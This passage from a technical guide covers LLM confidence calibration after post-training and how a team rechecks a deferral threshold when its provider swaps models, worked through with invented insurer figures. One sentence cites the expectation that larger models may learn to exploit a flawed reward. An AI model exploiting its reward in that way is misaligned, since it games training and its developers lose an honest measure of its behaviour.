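The DPO margin can keep growing with every pass over the same preference pairs. Huang and colleagues bounded the loss so that it stops falling once a pair's margin reaches a ceiling, and the pair then no longer changes the model. The ceiling is 3.8 × e^−h, where h is the entropy of the starting model's predictions as a share of the maximum possible. It is 3.8 when the starting model is certain and 3.4 when its entropy is a tenth of the maximum.

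The main result is a 35.3% reduction in wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. It comes from the same long run on Mistral-7B in which standard DPO kept increasing the number of confident errors from an initial 1,615.

| Epochs | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, bounded DPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
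| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

Most of the reduction comes from avoiding the errors that standard DPO added. After eight epochs, standard DPO had added 794 errors to the original 1,615, while the bounded version had removed only 56 of them. The ceiling also prevented the loss of accuracy that came with standard DPO. After one epoch, the reductions for four starting models ranged from 2.4% to 10.8%. The ceiling gave no benefit on Qwen3-8B, where standard DPO did not produce a growing margin.

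Counting errors above a fixed confidence threshold can also overstate the benefit. The bounded version's ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 between the first and tenth epochs while its accuracy stayed the same, so its average confidence was probably still rising even though fewer wrong answers reached 0.95. A team that tries this method should compare selective risk at equal coverage, and should also consider stopping DPO after one epoch, which avoids most of the same damage with no downside.

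### Calibration-aware fine-tuning after RL

Fine-tuning can also restore a confidence signal after RL has finished. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained it with GRPO. For classification tasks, the signal was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total for all the allowed labels. For open answers, it was a yes-or-no version of P(True):

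P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

They then fine-tuned the model on seven tasks and on yes-or-no questions about whether its own answers to those tasks were right. As in pretraining, the next-token loss moves the probability of "Yes" toward the share of answers that are right. For comparison, they trained two other copies on the same data, one with GRPO and one with DPO.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
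|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| More RL (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

SFT improved both ranking and calibration, which rescaling the original scores could not have done. But its effect on accuracy depended on the source of the training answers. Accuracy on a grade-school mathematics dataset was 92.5% before SFT. It fell to 83.1% after SFT on the dataset's worked solutions, but rose to 94.6% when the model was trained on its own correct solutions instead.

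Changing the threshold also had more effect with the fine-tuned model. In one test, a system looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below the threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few scores fell between those values. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system looked up documents for 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain that came from doing so for every question.

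Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so the gain on unfamiliar questions could be much smaller. The training included graded examples of the model's own answers, so the improvement may come more from those examples than from restoring what the model knew before RL. The method also needs token probabilities when the model is used, so it can't work with APIs that return only text.

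### What each method needs

Every method here requires control of the model's training, so an operator who can only send prompts to a closed model can't use any of them. The methods differ in the data they need and in how much compute each answer takes after training.

| Method | Data for training | Needs after training | Largest model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Questions with checkable answers | One response with a stated confidence | 8 billion |
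| DCPO | Questions with checkable answers, several responses to each | One response with a stated confidence | 8 billion |
| RLSR | Questions with checkable answers, in large batches | One response with a stated confidence | 8 billion |
| RLSR with agreement | Questions with checkable answers, 32 responses to each | Eight responses | 7 billion |
| PPO-M | Preference pairs and an existing reward model | One response with a stated confidence | 8 billion |
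| PPO-C | Prompts and a reward model | One response with a stated confidence | 8 billion |
| Bounded DPO | Preference pairs | Token probabilities | 8 billion |
| SFT after RL | Graded answers from the model itself | Token probabilities, plus a short second call for open answers | 4 billion |

All of these results come from small open models. Xie and colleagues measured the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter model but did not retrain it. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 over the seven tasks. The reward formulas don't depend on model size, but their side effects might. Damani and colleagues expect a model's size to partly determine whether it learns to exploit a flawed reward, and larger models may learn exploits that the small ones did not.

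## Checking a pipeline when its model is replaced

Most teams that run a deferral system don't train its model. They get a new version on the provider's schedule, but their threshold was set for the old one. Checking the pipeline takes five steps, illustrated below with invented figures for an insurer. Before starting, the team has to know that its model has changed.

### Pinned versions and silent changes

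A pinned version is a model name that always refers to the same weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says every full model ID is pinned, but some short aliases for older Claude models move to the latest snapshot. Google offers Gemini aliases that switch to each new stable version without changes to the customer's code. On Azure, Microsoft lets customers set a deployment to upgrade when a new default version appears, to upgrade when its current version expires, or never to upgrade automatically. A deployment with the last setting returns errors once its model retires. That setting is the safest for a deferral system, provided that an error sends the case to a person.

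Some services choose a model for each request. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's model router accepts changes to its pool of models by default, and that each response includes the name of the model that produced it. A system that uses such a router should log that name and keep a separate threshold for each model.

Anthropic warns that even when a model's weights are pinned, changes to its request routing, safety classifiers or sampling can slightly alter behaviour under the same ID. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm for such changes. It repeatedly sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average log probabilities with those from an earlier batch. Hourly checks on 189 API endpoints over more than four months detected 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. At GPT-4.1 prices, the test costs about $0.14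 a year. It needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter gateway returned, and it can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. The right response to an alarm is to rerun the labelled cases described in step 1.

Notice periods limit how long the full check can take. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare outputs, latency and cost, but anyone running a deferral system also has to compare the models' confidence.

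### Step 1: Keep a labelled set of real cases

The set should be a random sample of recent cases, including those that the system handled automatically. A sample from the review queue alone would leave out the old model's confident errors. People should decide the right answer to each case without seeing the model's answer. The team should also keep the set on its own systems, because a provider can withdraw its tools. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on November 30, 2026.

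The size of the set depends on how many cases the models accept, because only accepted cases count towards selective risk. Suppose the old model is wrong on 2% of accepted cases and the new one on 4%. With n accepted cases from each, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / n) = √(0.058 / n).

A test at the 5% significance level counts a difference as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark 80% of the time (80% power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.02 equal to 2.80 × √(0.058 / n) gives

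n = 2.80² × 0.058 / 0.02² ≈ 1,140.

The last column below converts this into a number of labelled cases, rounded up to the next hundred, for a system that accepts 40% of the cases it receives.

| Error rates to tell apart | Accepted cases from each model | Labelled cases at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 6% | 380 | 1,000 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 2,900 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,830 | 9,600 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 | 5,800 |

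Halving both error rates roughly doubles the number of cases needed, and halving the gap between them more than triples it. The formula treats the two samples as independent. When both models answer the same cases, they often make the same mistakes, so a paired comparison may need fewer cases.

The insurer labels 6,000 recent claim files. This is enough to choose a threshold on one half and test it on the other, since the old model would accept about 1,200 files in each half.

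### Step 2: Run both versions with the production prompt

Both versions of the model should get the same prompt and settings as the live system, and each score should come from the call that produced the answer. Running the old version twice shows how much the scores vary when the model hasn't changed.

The insurer records two signals for each version and applies its current threshold of 0.95 to both.

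| Measure | Old, token probability | New, token probability | Old, stated confidence | New, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all files | 88% | 91% | 88% | 91% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Distinct scores, to three decimals | 412 | 171 | 9 | 4 |
| Coverage at 0.95 | 40% | 65% | 55% | 88% |
| Selective risk at 0.95 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 8.2% |

The insurer acts on token probability. The new model makes fewer errors than the old one (540 compared with 720), but more of them pass the threshold and skip review (156 compared with 48). The insurer could not see this increase in the review queue. Handlers would correct nearly the same share of the files they receive, 18.3% with the new model and 18.7% with the old one, and the queue would be 42% shorter.

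The insurer compares the models at equal coverage to find out whether a new threshold alone would solve the problem. *CHASE* (2026) uses a standard coverage of 80% because thresholds carried over to new data accept a different share of cases. At a threshold of 0.98, the new model also accepts 40% of files, but 3.0% of those are wrong, compared with 2.0% for the old model. The new model is worse at ranking the files it scores highest, so a new threshold can only partly make up for the change.

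A similar pattern appears in real models. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions each and asked them whether to keep each answer and whether to bet on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (94.3% and 92.6%), but its AUROC was lower (0.52 and 0.56). Each model made fewer than 40 errors, so the difference in AUROC could be due to chance. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers, and the few it withdrew were right as often as those it kept. Cacioli estimates that models above 95% accuracy may need 1,000 or more questions for a stable result, because they make few errors.

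The insurer should also list the files that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. There are 210 of these in the example, and 90 of them are above the threshold. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would catch such cases in five updates within model families, all of which raised average accuracy. Among multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence predicted which ones it would now miss, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on the larger dataset. But in a live system, nobody knows which questions the old model would get right, and over all the questions the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.63. Sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model gave a clear net gain in only one of the three tests they discuss. In the other two, the errors this fixed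 did little more than offset the correct new answers it lost. A team that keeps the old model as a fallback should therefore measure both the errors fixed and the correct answers lost.

### Telling the kinds of change apart

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, offer a way to diagnose a change before choosing a repair. They studied AI judges that score research proposals. These are quality scores, not confidence scores, but a threshold on either can fail in the same three ways. The protocol takes about 200 calls and asks three questions in order:

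1. **Has the score stopped varying?** If more than half of the items get the same score, or good and flawed items score almost alike, the team shouldn't deploy the new version. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 93% of proposals got one identical score.
2. **Has the order changed?** If the old and new versions agree on the order less than each version agrees with itself on a second run, the team should rescore everything with the new version or stay with the old one.
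3. **Has only the scale moved?** If more than 10% of items change sides at the cutoff, recalibration is enough.

Zhang and Yang set these limits after seeing some of their data, then tested them on two further pairs of models. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, a test on 48 proposals gave the diagnosis "recalibrate", and 12.5% of the proposals fell on different sides of the cutoff under the two models. On a larger set, the share was 33%, and recalibration reduced it to 19%. A small test can therefore identify the kind of change but badly underestimate its size. The result also depends on the prompt. Rewording the instructions restored part of the variation that Mistral-Small 3.2's scores had lost, and its scores on code reviews still varied normally.

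For the insurer, token probability has changed in both scale and order. Stated confidence has nearly stopped varying, so it can't replace token probability.

### Step 3: Refit the threshold and test it on other cases

The insurer allows an error rate of up to 2% on automatic decisions. It chooses a threshold using only the first 3,000 files. The lowest threshold within the limit is 0.99, which accepts 770 files with 14 errors (1.8%). On the other 3,000 files, the same threshold accepts 750 with 15 errors (2.0%).

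This result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.1%, at 95% confidence. An insurer that needs a certified 2% limit would have to grade more accepted files.

With the costs used throughout, 100 for an error and 5 for a review, 1,000 files would work out as follows:

| Model and threshold | Handled automatically | Errors among these | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 600 | 3,800 |
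| New, 0.95 | 650 | 26 | 350 | 4,350 |
| New, 0.98 | 400 | 12 | 600 | 4,200 |
| New, 0.99 | 250 | 5 | 750 | 4,250 |

The new model is more accurate but costs more than the old one at every threshold in the table. If the old model were still going to be available, the insurer would do better to keep it or look for a better signal in the new one. But the provider is retiring the old model, so the insurer plans to launch the new one with a threshold of 0.99. At 5,000 files a week, it will need handlers for 750 more reviews each week.

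### Step 4: Run the new model in parallel before it acts

For two weeks, the old model keeps making the decisions while the new one processes the same live files and the insurer only logs its outputs. Based on the labelled set, the insurer expects the new model to accept 25% of files, but it accepts 34%. The insurer finds that the live system adds a request for a short explanation to the prompt, which the test prompt lacked. The insurer reruns the labelled set with the live prompt and repeats step 3. The threshold moves to 0.993, which again gives 25% coverage and 2% selective risk.

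A parallel run also supplies some labels at no extra cost. Of the 10,000 files in those two weeks, the new model would have accepted 2,500 at the corrected threshold. The old model deferred 800 of these, so handlers decided them anyway. The insurer has to pay for checks only on a sample of the other 1,700, which both models accepted.

The logs should let the team replay each decision. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) lists what such a record needs: the input's identifier, the model version, the probabilities, the threshold in force and the final routing. With these fields, the insurer can calculate, without calling the model again, what a different threshold would have accepted last month.

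A team can run the old and new versions in parallel only while both are available. In Azure's government clouds, Microsoft typically offers one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap between versions, so a team there should finish steps 1 to 3 soon after the new version arrives.

### Step 5: Check a random sample of accepted cases

After launch, people have to check some of the cases that the system handles on its own, because the model's confident errors never appear among the deferred cases. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends randomized human auditing as the default wherever a team can pay for it. A random audit gives an unbiased estimate because the team controls how the cases are selected. A panel of AI judges needs no human labels, but its estimate depends on assumptions about the judges' errors.

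The selection rate can vary, as long as the team sets the rates beforehand and corrects for them. Suppose the insurer's system accepts 1,250 files in a week, 900 small claims and 350 large ones. Auditors check 5% of the small claims (45 files) and find one error. They check 20% of the large claims (70 files) and find four.

| Claims | Accepted | Audited | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
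| Small | 900 | 45 | 1 | 1 / 0.05 = 20 |
| Large | 350 | 70 | 4 | 4 / 0.20 = 20 |

The estimate is 40 errors in 1,250 files, or 3.2%. Dividing the five errors by the 115 audited files would give 4.3%, which is too high because large claims are over-represented in the audit.

Five errors are too few to justify changing the threshold. Comparing one model with a fixed limit takes fewer cases than comparing two models, though. To detect a rate of 4% against a limit of 2%, with the same power and significance level as before, the insurer needs about

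(1.96 × √0.0196 + 0.84 × √0.0384)² / 0.02² ≈ 480

audited files, if every accepted file is equally likely to be audited. At 115 a week, that takes just over four weeks.

Testing each week's sample separately would produce too many false alarms. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve weeks is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% if nothing has changed. Anytime-valid methods keep the overall false-alarm rate within its limit however often the team checks the results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests such a method, which combines human audits with scores from AI judges. The method stayed valid at audit rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, and when the judges were biased or tended to make the same errors. Poor judges only increase the number of human labels it needs.

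An average can hide a weak category. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. An audit that chose each case based on earlier results shifted toward the weak categories. The insurer can start with something simpler and report error rates separately for each type of claim.

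Other projects already use or recommend parts of this procedure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a deployed system for measuring harmful content that sends a random sample of each day's items to people. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) discusses a planned monitor of attitudes to homelessness for a US city. It calls for a new audit after every change of model, prompt or categories, and at least once a quarter. For a category that makes up 5% of posts, it suggests about 200 items per audit. The insurer would need more, since 200 accepted files with a 2% error rate would contain only four errors on average.

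### Warning signs between audits

Some problems show up in routine logs before an audit has enough cases to confirm them.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deferrals, with no gain in accuracy on the labelled set | Scores rose after post-training or a prompt edit | Selective risk at the old coverage |
| Scores bunched at the top | Post-training sharpened token probabilities, or the model states the same number almost every time | Number of distinct scores, and a second signal |
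| Errors found only downstream, in complaints or overpayments | Confident errors, with no audit of accepted cases | A random sample of accepted cases |
| A sudden rise in deferrals | Longer answers, or an API that no longer returns scores | Tokens per answer and missing scores |
| Low-scoring answers right more often than high-scoring ones | A reversed scale in the prompt or the code, or a signal that training has inverted | Raw responses, then AUROC on the labelled set |
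| Coverage changes for one type of case | New products, customers or document formats | Selective risk for that type |

In Cacioli's test, DeepSeek-R1 gave a reversed signal. It withdrew 82% of its answers, and 98.6% of those were right, compared with 25.3% of the answers it kept. Its AUROC was 0.03, so reversing the signal would give 0.97, far better than any other model in the test. R1 may have misread the two options, but a system that acted on the answers it kept would have acted mostly on errors.

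### What evaluators ask developers to report

Better calibration reporting by developers would give operators an early warning before they begin their own tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) that calibration should be treated as a standard property of every model. As an illustration rather than a full survey, they checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included such results in 2023.

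One proposal is to report a calibration score with every benchmark result, show it in a separate column on leaderboards, and have reviewers of research papers treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. Evaluators would also name the confidence signal they test. Most benchmarks for multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code already grade each answer, so developers only have to add a confidence score. For open-ended writing, researchers haven't yet agreed on how to define either confidence or correctness.

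*Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems* proposes a minimum reporting standard for systems under human oversight, based on metrics that count confident errors separately from deferrals. This standard is closer to what the insurer needs. For a deferral system, AUROC is usually more useful than calibration, since recalibration can't repair a poor ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful of the two for deployment because it ignores the values of the scores. Developers could also publish AUROC and a risk-coverage curve without collecting more data, since both use the same scores and grades as ECE.
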